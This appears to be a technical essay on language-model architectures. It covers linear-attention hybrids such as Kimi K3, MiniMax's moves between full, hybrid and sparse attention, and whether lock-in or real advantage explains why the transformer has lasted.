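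Suppose keys and values have two numbers each. A token with key (1, 0) and value (3, 5) puts 3 and 5 in the first row of S. A token with key (0, 1) and value (2, 4) puts 2 and 4 in the second row. A query of (1, 0) then returns (3, 5), the value the first token stored.

### Overwriting and forgetting

Simple addition gives wrong results when a fact changes. *Kimi K3*, an explanation by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. If a third token in the two-number example has key (1, 0) and value (7, 1), the first row becomes (10, 6), which is neither the old value nor the new one.

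The delta rule fixes this. Before writing, the layer reads what S already returns for the key, here (3, 5). It then adds only the difference between the new value and the old one, which is (4, −4), so the row becomes (7, 1). A learned number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to add. With β at 0.5, the row would become (5, 3).

Old content on other subjects stays in the table and interferes. If two keys point in directions 60 degrees apart, a query for one also returns half of the other's value. Keys of 128 numbers allow only 128 directions at right angles to each other, so a table that holds more than 128 items has to mix some of them. Many designs therefore shrink the whole table slightly before each write, by a factor α. With both additions, the update is

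new S = αS + β × k × (v − r)

where r is what αS returns for the key k.

State-space models, which came from control theory, have arrived at nearly the same formula. Mamba-2 shrinks its state and adds the new table but has no delta rule. Gated DeltaNet shrinks its state and also uses the delta rule. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), gives each row of the table its own α, so it can keep 99% of one row and only half of another. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the α values are equal, and that a single β still controls the whole correction.

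*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) compared the three designs in tiny two-layer networks. The networks had to reverse a random string, look up values by their labels, and keep track of 64 stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate on all three tasks as the strings grew to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2 failed all of them.

### What a million tokens cost

Each layer of a large model runs many lookups in parallel, each called a head. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, a full-attention head stores 256 numbers per token, while a linear-attention head stores a single 128-by-128 table.

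| Tokens read | Numbers stored by a full-attention head | Numbers stored by a linear-attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 8,000 | About 2 million | 16,384 |
| 1,000,000 | 256 million | 16,384 |

At a million tokens, the full-attention head stores about 15,600 times as much. In practice the gap is smaller because heads usually share keys and values or compress them. M2, the MiniMax model that returned to full attention, has 48 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, which cuts storage to a sixth.

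K3 compresses the store much further. According to SGLang's figures for a system of eight GPUs, its 24 attention layers use 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, or 27 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers used the same compressed attention, they would need about 105 gigabytes. The 69 recurrent layers need 54 megabytes, however long the text is. At a million tokens, the attention layers therefore use over 99% of this memory, though they are only about a quarter of the layers.

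Linear attention saves little on short texts. Its theoretical break-even point is a few thousand tokens, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports a speed advantage from about 8,000. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the hybrid processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the full-attention model and was clearly faster from 128,000. Long prompts have become common because agents' prompts include code, documents and the agents' own earlier steps.

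### Why a few attention layers remain

A fixed-size state can't reproduce an arbitrarily long text exactly, as Jelassi and colleagues proved, so hybrids keep some layers that can look up any earlier token. The developer has to choose how many. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model with different proportions of these layers, using the same compute each time. The table gives each version's perplexity on text unlike the training data (lower is better).

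| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The scores for one and three KDA layers are nearly the same, so the main reason to use three is that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The test did not include a model with only KDA layers. Surprisingly, the model with only full attention did worse than most of the hybrids, so at this size the recurrent layers improved predictions as well as saving memory.

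One possible reason is that recurrent layers are good at tracking order. Attention alone ignores token order, so transformers usually add position information to the keys and queries. In a KDA layer, older content has gone through more rounds of shrinking and overwriting, which already shows roughly how old it is. Moonshot removed the added position information from the attention layers. In the Kimi Linear experiments, this raised the average score on long texts from 51.8 to 54.5.

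Other developers have settled on similar proportions. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median share of full-attention layers in seven models from 2026 was one quarter. That share may be close to the best one, or developers may be copying one another's published designs.

### MiniMax: linear, full, then sparse

*MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) described MiniMax's first large hybrid. It used full attention in one of every eight layers and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule, in the other seven. In June 2025, *MiniMax-M1* kept this design for a reasoning model. In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which used full attention in all 62 layers.

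Haohai Sun led M2's pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. After users asked why the company had gone back to full attention, Sun gave two main reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

The first was that the tests had been misleading. During the development of MiniMax-01, small hybrids matched full attention on the usual benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and long texts. A larger hybrid then showed clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts that each depend on the one before. The team devised a test that needed less computing and revealed the problem, then improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun did not know whether that test would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or what other weaknesses it might miss. Telling a real difference from noise also takes far more computing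 on harder tasks.

The second reason was immature software. Many linear designs left GPUs waiting for memory even during training, and three problems remained when the models served users.

- Rounding errors do more damage in a recurrent state, because each update builds on the last. This makes it harder to store the state in fewer bits.
- Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. A KV cache only grows, so requests can share the part that covers the common opening. A recurrent layer overwrites its state, so each request needs its own copy.
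- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. If it rejects some, an attention layer can delete their keys and values, but a recurrent layer has to go back to an earlier state.

MiniMax never published scores that show the linear hybrid's weakness in reasoning. Its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the weakness in words but gives figures only for a different design, sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the weakness was, or whether linear attention itself caused it. The hybrid had no delta rule and only half the share of full-attention layers that Moonshot later chose, and either difference could have contributed to the weakness.

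By June 2026 MiniMax had released M3, which uses sparse attention. Sparse attention keeps the exponential formula but applies it to only a small part of the text. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how it chooses that part.

1. The model divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. For each new token, a small extra component compares a short query with every earlier token. Each block gets the score of its best-matching token.
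3. The model picks 16 blocks and always includes the most recent one.
4. Ordinary attention then reads those blocks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens.

In a text of a million tokens, ordinary attention covers about 0.2% of it. Backpropagation can't directly train the choice of blocks because that choice is all-or-nothing, a problem the perceptron's threshold units also had. Lai and colleagues instead train the extra component to imitate how full attention distributes its shares within the chosen blocks.

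Sparse attention reduces computation but doesn't shrink the store, because the model may need any block later. The scoring in step 2 still compares every token with every earlier one. Lai and colleagues calculate that their method cuts attention arithmetic 28.4-fold at a million tokens. By their formula, scoring makes up nearly 90% of the remaining arithmetic, and the saving can't exceed 32-fold at any text length.

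The test compared two models with 109 billion weights, one with full attention and one with sparse attention, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. Their errors during training were almost identical. The sparse model scored 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 77.5 against 75.0 at finding information in texts of 32,000 tokens. It did slightly worse on some other tests, including a set of difficult reasoning tasks (66.6 against 67.7). At a million tokens, the sparse model read prompts 14.2 times faster than the full-attention model and wrote 7.6 times faster. MiniMax's launch post instead reports speedups of more than 9 and 15 times, because it compares M3 with the company's previous generation.

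Sparse attention also avoided much of the software problem because it could reuse tools built for ordinary attention, which was part of the reason Lai and colleagues chose it. The open-source serving program vLLM supported M3 on the day of its release, including speculative decoding and the reuse of shared prompt openings. MiniMax returned to full attention for one generation, but over the long term its models are still moving away from it.

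### Moonshot's case for recurrence

Zhang and colleagues at Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* on October 30, 2025, the same month MiniMax released M2. They trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. One model had only full attention. The other two had three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. One used Gated DeltaNet for its recurrent layers and the other used KDA.

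| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER (finding information in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions that combine several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

*Kimi Linear* claims in its abstract a clear win over full attention on every task, but its tables contain exceptions. The KDA hybrid tied with full attention on MATH and lost to it on Frames, which tests something close to the multi-hop reasoning that worried MiniMax. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged lower than full attention on long-text tasks, so the result depended on the kind of recurrent layer.

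At a million tokens, the KDA hybrid could generate text about six times faster. Most of that speedup came from using the memory it saved to serve more requests at once. With a single request, it was 2.2 times faster.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models with up to 1.7 billion active weights, and found that full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same error. The fitted exponents were 0.0536 for full attention and 0.0527 for the hybrid. If the curves are extrapolated, full attention has the lower error beyond around 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute used to train the largest model in the fit, and such a small difference between exponents may be noise. But the data give no sign that the hybrid's advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seemed to. The models were trained on texts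 of only 4,096 tokens, which are too short for linear attention to save much compute.

These experiments don't answer Sun's main objection. The weaknesses at MiniMax appeared when the models became larger, so they could have gone unnoticed again in a model with 3 billion active weights. Moonshot next built a far larger model.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 58 times as many as the test model, with 104 billion active for each token. It accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch post, reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its predecessor. This is a weak measure of how much recurrence helps, because Moonshot also changed the training data, the feed-forward layers and the connections between layers. Nobody has trained a version of K3 with only full attention for comparison.

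One of those changes applies attention across layers. Each layer of a transformer normally receives the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. In K3, a layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier groups of layers, using scores like those that ordinary attention gives to earlier tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that this improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training.

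Some of the missing software also arrived with K3. SGLang now saves read-only copies of the recurrent state at certain points, so requests that start with the same text can reuse the processing of that text. Each new request gets its own copy of the saved state and continues from there. Sun had predicted that such problems were solvable, and solving this one took about nine months.

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. It kept all 69 KDA layers and replaced the 24 full-attention layers with a sparse kind developed by DeepSeek, another Chinese company. DeepSeek's version selects up to 2,048 individual tokens for each query, whereas MiniMax's selects blocks. No layer of K3.1 Pro therefore applies attention to the whole of a long text. The model combines recurrent layers, which MiniMax dropped, with sparse attention, which MiniMax adopted instead. Whether it still counts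 as a transformer depends on the definition.

In its launch post for K3, Moonshot said the model trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the others in the comparison. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, not only Moonshot's, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. K3's results suggest that a model with mostly recurrent layers can perform near the frontier. They can't show whether those layers help, because performance also depends on data, computing power and the later stages of training.

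### Other hybrids

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open ones, tried Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025. It then brought a similar hybrid design to its main series with Qwen3.5, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) dates to February 15, 2026. Even Nvidia, which makes the GPUs that suit attention so well, combines Mamba-2 layers with only a few attention layers in its Nemotron 3 models.

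KDA has spread beyond Moonshot and appears in GLM-5.3-Flash. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models with 5 to 15 billion weights lowered the error by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The model's developers had no obvious reason to favour Moonshot's design, so this is better evidence for KDA than Moonshot's own tests. But it compares two recurrent layers and doesn't show how either performs against full attention.

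Some hybrids pair linear attention only with sliding-window layers. Their memory then stops growing altogether, but no layer can look up a distant token directly.

### Converting a trained transformer

A developer with a good transformer can replace some of its attention layers and continue training, instead of training a new model from scratch. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a large model, carry over unchanged. MiniMax has published results for two such conversions, one to sliding-window attention for M2 and one to sparse attention in the research for M3.

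| | Sliding-window attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens | 400 billion tokens, after 2.6 trillion with full attention |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 before, 85.6 after | 67.0 with full attention, 66.8 converted |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90 before, 72 after | Not reported separately |
| All RULER tests at 128,000 tokens | Not reported | 72.0 with full attention, 72.1 converted |
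| Programming (HumanEval) | Not reported | 61.0 with full attention, 57.9 converted |

Tests of general knowledge or short texts alone would not have revealed the damage to the sliding-window model. Even its RULER scores at 32,000 tokens did not change. But when the prompt contained a grammar book for a rare language, its score for translating into that language fell from 44.8 to 27.2. After further training on examples of good answers, it scored 21.0 on a telecoms customer-service task, compared with 32.5 for full attention, though it did better than full attention on a similar task for shops.

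Sun attributes the loss to heads that learn early in pretraining to find and copy distant information, and that later training can hardly change. The team tried to identify these heads and leave them unchanged, but could not find them all. The sparse conversion probably did better because its selection depends on content, so a head that retrieves a distant name can still reach it. Its results at 128,000 tokens came after 400 billion tokens of conversion training and a further 140 billion on long texts, together about a fifth of the tokens used to train the original model.

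Neither experiment converted a model to linear attention. That is a bigger change because the new layers have to learn what to store in a fixed-size table, and exact recall is the ability most at risk. A common method is distillation, which *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) applies to hybrids for very long texts. The new layers first learn to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers they replace, and then the whole model learns to match the original's predictions.

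### Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model typically starts with a row of blanks and repeatedly fills in the ones it is most confident about until none are left, rather than writing from left to right. In training, it learns to restore tokens hidden at random.

Suppose a diffusion model writes a 1,000-token answer in 50 rounds. An ordinary model would need 1,000 consecutive rounds, so the diffusion model could be much faster. But it processes all 1,000 positions in every round, for a total of 50,000. The method therefore suits a GPU that would otherwise be waiting for memory, and is less attractive when a company serves many users at once and already keeps its GPUs busy. Filling in several blanks at the same time can also produce words that don't fit together, because the model predicts each one without access to the others.

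Google presented an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception sells diffusion models called Mercury, which it promotes mainly for their speed. Most language models still write from left to right, including Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.5. Diffusion could succeed without replacing the transformer, because the network that fills in the blanks is usually a transformer.

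### What is public about the closed models

The companies behind the leading closed models publish far less than Moonshot or MiniMax. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as a transformer but withheld its size and other details of its architecture. Google described the Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers in a 2025 report. Anthropic has not published the architecture of its Claude models. This is not enough to work out how many layers of a current closed model use full attention, or whether any are recurrent.

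OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, alternate full attention with sliding-window layers, so half their layers attend only to nearby text. This is indirect evidence of how OpenAI builds its flagship models, which may be different.

MiniMax notes that texts of a million tokens have become standard for the best closed models. Their developers must have found some way to limit the computation and memory that attention needs, but compressed keys and values, sliding windows, sparse attention and recurrent layers would all help, so the long texts don't show that these models are hybrids. The trend towards hybrids is well documented only for open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

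## Whether the transformer lasts through lock-in or advantage

The transformer has lasted since 2017, though hybrid models replace most of its attention layers and keep the rest of its design. It may have lasted because it is better than its rivals, or because so many people already use it that a better rival can't get started, which economists call lock-in. The two explanations imply different forecasts, because an advantage ends when somebody invents something better, while lock-in could hold back a better invention for years.

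### A model of lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each new adopter picks the one with the higher payoff. The payoff is a fixed benefit, which depends on the adopter's needs, plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of that technology, because technologies often improve as more people use them.

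Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Some adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, and the others value B at 10 and A at 8. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway if

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B)

Even a person who prefers B will choose A once A leads by more than 20 adopters. With 80 adopters of A and 59 of B, for example, A is worth 16.0 to this person and B is worth 15.9. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead only grows. In general, a technology locks in once its lead exceeds the strength of the preference against it divided by the bonus per adopter.

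If both kinds of adopter are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead rises and falls at random. On average, it takes a little over 400 adoptions for one technology to lead by more than 20, and either can win. Suppose instead that A's supporters prefer it by 3 and B's supporters prefer theirs by only 1. A then wins once it leads by more than 10, while B needs a lead of more than 30, but A still loses about a quarter of the time.

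Another of Arthur's examples is closer to the situation of a new architecture. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter and everyone after choose A, so B never improves. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

Puffert reports an objection by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that if B had an owner who could foresee this, the owner could pay people to adopt B early and recover the money later. In this example, payments totalling 63, spread over the first 20 adopters, would be enough at the start. Once 90 people have adopted A, the owner would have to pay about 383, spread over 50 adopters.

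A large AI company is in a similar position to B's owner, because it trains its own models and keeps the savings. But it has less reason to invest in an idea that competitors can copy for free. The bonus may also run out. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) pointed out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use level off. Software tools probably behave this way, since the first fast kernel for an operation helps far more than the fifth.

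### The keyboard dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that lock-in explains why the QWERTY keyboard has lasted. By his account, typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought those machines to suit trained typists, and new typists learned QWERTY to suit the offices. He concluded that this had shut out the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which experiments had found to be better.

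In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the largest claims for Dvorak were dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. For someone who types for two hours a day, a 4% gain in speed saves about five minutes a day. But Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typing on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any had.

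Both sides may be partly right, since QWERTY could have won by chance and still have done typists very little harm. A claim that lock-in protects an inferior technology needs evidence that adoption led to further adoption and that the excluded rival is enough better to matter.

Railway track is a clearer case of lock-in. George Stephenson took the standard gauge from old coal tramways, and it spread even though most engineers preferred a wider one, because connecting railways need matching track. Language models don't have to match each other. A customer sends text and gets text back, whatever network produces it. New adopters of the transformer therefore benefit from earlier ones mainly through shared tools, published recipes and trained people, and a rich company can pay for its own.

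### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | If lock-in protects the transformer | If the transformer has a lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gets equal compute and equally careful tuning | It wins, but few people use it | It loses |
| Both designs get larger | The rival keeps its lead or extends it | The rival falls further behind |
| Good software for the rival becomes available | Use of the rival rises | Use stays low |

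### Comparisons from 2021 and 2022

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but few had come into wide use. Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt and tested more than 40 of them in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline transformer had 223 million weights and was trained on about 34 billion tokens of web text. Nearly all the variants used the same training settings, and most had about the same number of weights or operations as the baseline.

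Most of the changes did not help. The baseline finished with an error of 1.838. SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate to the feed-forward layers, lowered it to 1.789. Two designs that replaced attention with convolutions, which combine only nearby words, finished at 1.989 and 2.047. Most of the changes that did help were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

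The finding about the codebase suggests a mild form of lock-in, because an idea may work best with the software and settings its inventors used. Narang and colleagues tested this for one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two did better than the original. The best cut the error early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Narang and colleagues stressed that the design still did worse than the baseline, but tuning had closed about 60% of the gap, partly by making the model slightly larger and repeating the layer fewer times.

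These tests compared models at one size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion weights to see which architectures improve fastest as they grow. They fitted a line to each architecture's results at different levels of compute, with a steeper slope meaning faster improvement. These slopes are on a different scale from the exponents in earlier sections.

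| Architecture | Slope | Error, smallest model | Error, largest model | Language understanding (SuperGLUE), largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 2.47 | 1.49 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 | 2.45 | 1.55 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 64.1 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 2.88 | 2.16 | 52.4 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 2.01 | 1.62 | 75.2 |

The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. We would expect this if the ordinary transformer had a lasting advantage. The Performer, an early form of linear attention, did much worse throughout, although its largest version had only a quarter as many weights as the largest transformer.

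However, two of these results would have misled a forecaster. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a very low slope, but Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled its largest version badly. Many of the largest open-weight models, including Kimi K3, now use mixture-of-experts layers. Linear attention also looked unpromising in 2022, but it came back with the delta rule and learned forgetting. A slope measures how one version of an idea scales with one training recipe, and later versions may scale quite differently.

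### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 test with 19 other changes, most of them newer. They used a transformer with 1.2 billion weights, trained each version on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starts to measure how much its score varied by chance. The baseline averaged 48.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

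Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes and set a strict threshold because some would look good by chance. Only two passed. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed in all three attempts to train it with 3 billion weights. Seven other promising versions beat the baseline at that size by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the researchers had trained the larger baseline only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they were.

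AttnRes, the attention across layers that Moonshot's researchers proposed, shows the limits of this method. It lowered the average score by more than six points at both model sizes, yet Moonshot built a version into K3. The idea may need larger models or different training settings. Using the same settings for every design favors the ordinary transformer, because researchers developed those settings for it.

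Older alternatives to the transformer still do badly on a simple copying task. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) compares transformers with two recurrent state-space models, an older gated recurrent network and a convolutional design. All the models used the same amount of compute to process an input. The alternatives got five times as many training steps as the transformers needed, but none performed as well. The test did not include newer recurrent layers that use the delta rule.

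Hybrids have done much better. For *Olmo Hybrid*, the Allen Institute for AI trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights to compare with its transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the sliding-window attention layers that make up three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers. During training on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid matched the transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens and its error on web text with 35% fewer. After the developers adapted both models to long texts by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens, and the transformer scored 70.9.

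However, the hybrid did worse than Olmo 3 on programming at the end of the main training stage, scoring 17.1 compared with 19.6. It moved slightly ahead after a further stage, but the developers had changed the data and other settings for that stage, so the earlier scores are the fairer comparison. The experiment also can't show how the hybrid would do against a transformer with full attention in every layer.

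The xLSTM is the best candidate for a good design that lock-in has kept out. In tests by Beck and colleagues, it beat the transformer at equal compute and kept improving at a steady rate with up to 2,200 training tokens per weight, 100 times the ratio that makes the best use of training compute. Companies often train small models on extra text like this because small models are cheaper to run. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM generated each token faster than the smallest transformer in the test.

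Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia nevertheless chose other recurrent layers and kept some attention. Lock-in isn't needed to explain why they kept attention, because a purely recurrent model has trouble with exact recall. Beck and colleagues did not test exact recall.

Neither explanation fully fits the record. Older rivals fell behind, as expected if the transformer has a lasting advantage. But hybrids matched or beat it in several controlled tests, which counts against a lasting advantage for full attention. Companies then began using the hybrids, which would not be expected if lock-in were strong.

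### The cost of switching and the search for alternatives

Switching architectures is still expensive. A company needs new kernels and serving software, and it has to find good training settings again and teach its staff a different design. MiniMax gave immature software as one of its reasons for returning to full attention in 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that only large laboratories can afford to switch to the hybrid on their own. In Moonshot's tests, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid, so the hybrid saved about 14%. If the switch cost $50 million, a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $140 million a year and recover the cost in about four months. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year would save only $1.4 million a year, so it would have to wait until somebody else published the tools.

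Risk can change the answer even for the rich laboratory. If the switch has a 10% chance of ruining a year of training, the expected loss is $100 million, and the laboratory ends the first year slightly worse off than if it had not switched. *Olmo Hybrid* notes that there was no consensus on whether the benefits of new architectures justify the risk and effort of scaling them up. Tay and colleagues had advised caution about expensive training runs on models that drastically change attention. This caution can look like lock-in from outside, but it should fade once another company has shown that the design works at scale.

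Companies are also looking for alternatives. Google, where the transformer began, paid for the tests by Tay and colleagues. NXAI develops the xLSTM, Inception sells text diffusion models, and several large companies have released hybrids. But companies don't usually disclose how much compute they devote to designs unlike the transformer, so outsiders can't tell how serious the search is.

Staff moves are weaker evidence. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had not publicly given a reason. The article also says that Google brought him back in 2024 through a licensing deal with the start-up Character.ai, for which it reportedly paid $2.7 billion. The price suggests that experienced designers are very scarce, which makes it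 harder for a newcomer to build a rival. But the move doesn't show that OpenAI wants to replace the transformer. Shazeer also proposed SwiGLU, so he has a record of improving the existing design.

### A frame with replaceable parts

A third possibility is that the transformer has lasted because people keep replacing its parts. Most of the 2017 design has changed, at least in some leading models.

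| Part | In 2017 | Later replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Position information | Fixed wave patterns added to the input | Rotated queries and keys; none in K3's attention layers |
| Normalisation | After each layer | Before each layer, usually in a simpler form |
| Feed-forward layers | A simple function that sets negative numbers to zero | Learned gates such as SwiGLU, often with many experts |
| Attention | Full attention, with separate keys and values for each head | Shared or compressed keys and values, sparse attention, recurrent layers |
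| Connections between layers | Each layer adds to a running total | Attention across earlier layers in K3 |

The transformer's remaining structure is a stack that alternates layers that combine information across positions with layers that process each position separately. New parts can often fit into this stack with little redesign. A Gated DeltaNet head can use the same kinds of queries, keys and values as an attention head, so *Olmo Hybrid* could swap entire layers with only slight changes to the model's dimensions.

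Arthur saw the same pattern in other technologies, including cars. Steam cars came in dozens of versions in 1904, so the competition between steam and petrol was between two changing collections of designs. Likewise, we can learn little about any particular part of the transformer from the success of its name. If the name covers every model with this kind of stack, it even covers the xLSTM, which has no attention layers.

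This view can exaggerate how much has changed. Seol objects that mixture-of-experts models aren't truly diverse, because all the experts have the same structure. The objection also applies to several changes in the table, such as moving the normalisation step. It is less convincing for recurrent layers, which change what a model can remember and compute.

The frame could also be locked in even if its parts are not. A new layer that fits the stack is easy to try because everything around it already works, but a design that doesn't fit has to be built from scratch. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out alternatives to the transformer, and both the xLSTM and *Olmo Hybrid* keep the alternating stack. So the good results of recent rivals are evidence against strong lock-in of full attention, but they provide little evidence about whether the frame is locked in.

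### What would change this assessment

So far, the transformer seems to have succeeded against older rivals because of a real advantage, but full attention in every layer looks replaceable. Some future results should change this view considerably.

- **Towards lock-in:** an independent team tunes a design from outside the frame as carefully as the best hybrid, and it wins on average error, exact recall and multi-step reasoning at sizes at least ten times apart. Two years after good software for it appears, the large companies still don't use it, and they have published no result that explains why.
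- **Towards a lasting advantage for attention:** hybrids lose their lead as they grow. For example, the 49% saving in *Olmo Hybrid* might disappear at 100 times the compute, even with mature software and separate tuning.
- **Towards the frame explanation:** leading models drop their last attention layers but keep the alternating stack, and their performance doesn't suffer.
- **Against the frame explanation:** a model without the alternating stack reaches the front rank, and other companies copy it within a year or two.

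## What would have predicted each outcome, and how forecasters have done

A forecaster can test a warning sign fairly by picking a date before each outcome, checking what the sign indicated on that date, and counting how often it was right.

### Seven signals and eight cases

The table applies this test to seven signals:

- Proof: a theorem showed a limit of the design.
- Experts: most specialists expected it to last, or to fail.
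- Benchmarks: it led or trailed on the tests people used at the time.
- Hardware: it ran well or badly on the mass-market chips of the day.
- Growth: measurements showed its advantage growing or shrinking with compute.
- Upkeep: people had to keep correcting it by hand.
- Adoption: people could or couldn't use it without changing their other tools.

A hit means the signal pointed to what later happened, and a miss means it pointed the other way. A dash means the evidence at the time was missing or mixed. Symbolic hybrids are left out because their designs had such different outcomes.

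| Case, date and outcome | Proof | Experts | Benchmarks | Hardware | Growth | Upkeep | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1970: revived | Miss | Miss | – | – | – | – | – |
| Expert systems, 1987: overtaken | – | – | Miss | Miss | – | Hit | – |
| Neural networks, 2000: took over | – | Miss | – | Miss | – | – | Miss |
| LSTM, mid-2017: overtaken | – | – | Miss | Hit | – | – | Miss |
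| Capsule networks, 2018: dead end so far | – | – | Miss | Hit | – | – | Hit |
| Linear attention, 2022: returned in hybrids | – | – | Miss | – | Miss | – | Hit |
| Transformer, 2022: still leads | – | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | – | Hit |
| Purely recurrent models, 2024: have not replaced the transformer | Hit | – | Miss | – | – | – | – |
| Hits and misses | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 |

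Several of these marks are debatable. As they stand, there are 11 hits and 13 misses, about what tossing a coin would give. The transformer accounts for five of the hits, and excluding it leaves 6 hits and 13 misses. More than half the cells are dashes, so forecasters usually had nothing to base a forecast on.

A benchmark lead has the worst record as a predictor of lasting success. XCON did better than the programs DEC had tried before it, the LSTM led language modelling in the month the transformer appeared, and capsule networks did very well on digits. But histories mostly record upsets, which makes a benchmark lead look less predictive than it is. A forecaster who predicted each January since 2019 that the transformer would still lead in December would have been right every time so far.

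Fit with hardware predicted the wrong outcome in 1987 and 2000 but has predicted the right one three times since. Asking whether the missing resource was getting cheaper would have given the right prediction in both early cases, because computing power was getting cheaper and experts' time wasn't. But a signal revised after the outcomes are known needs to be tested on new cases.

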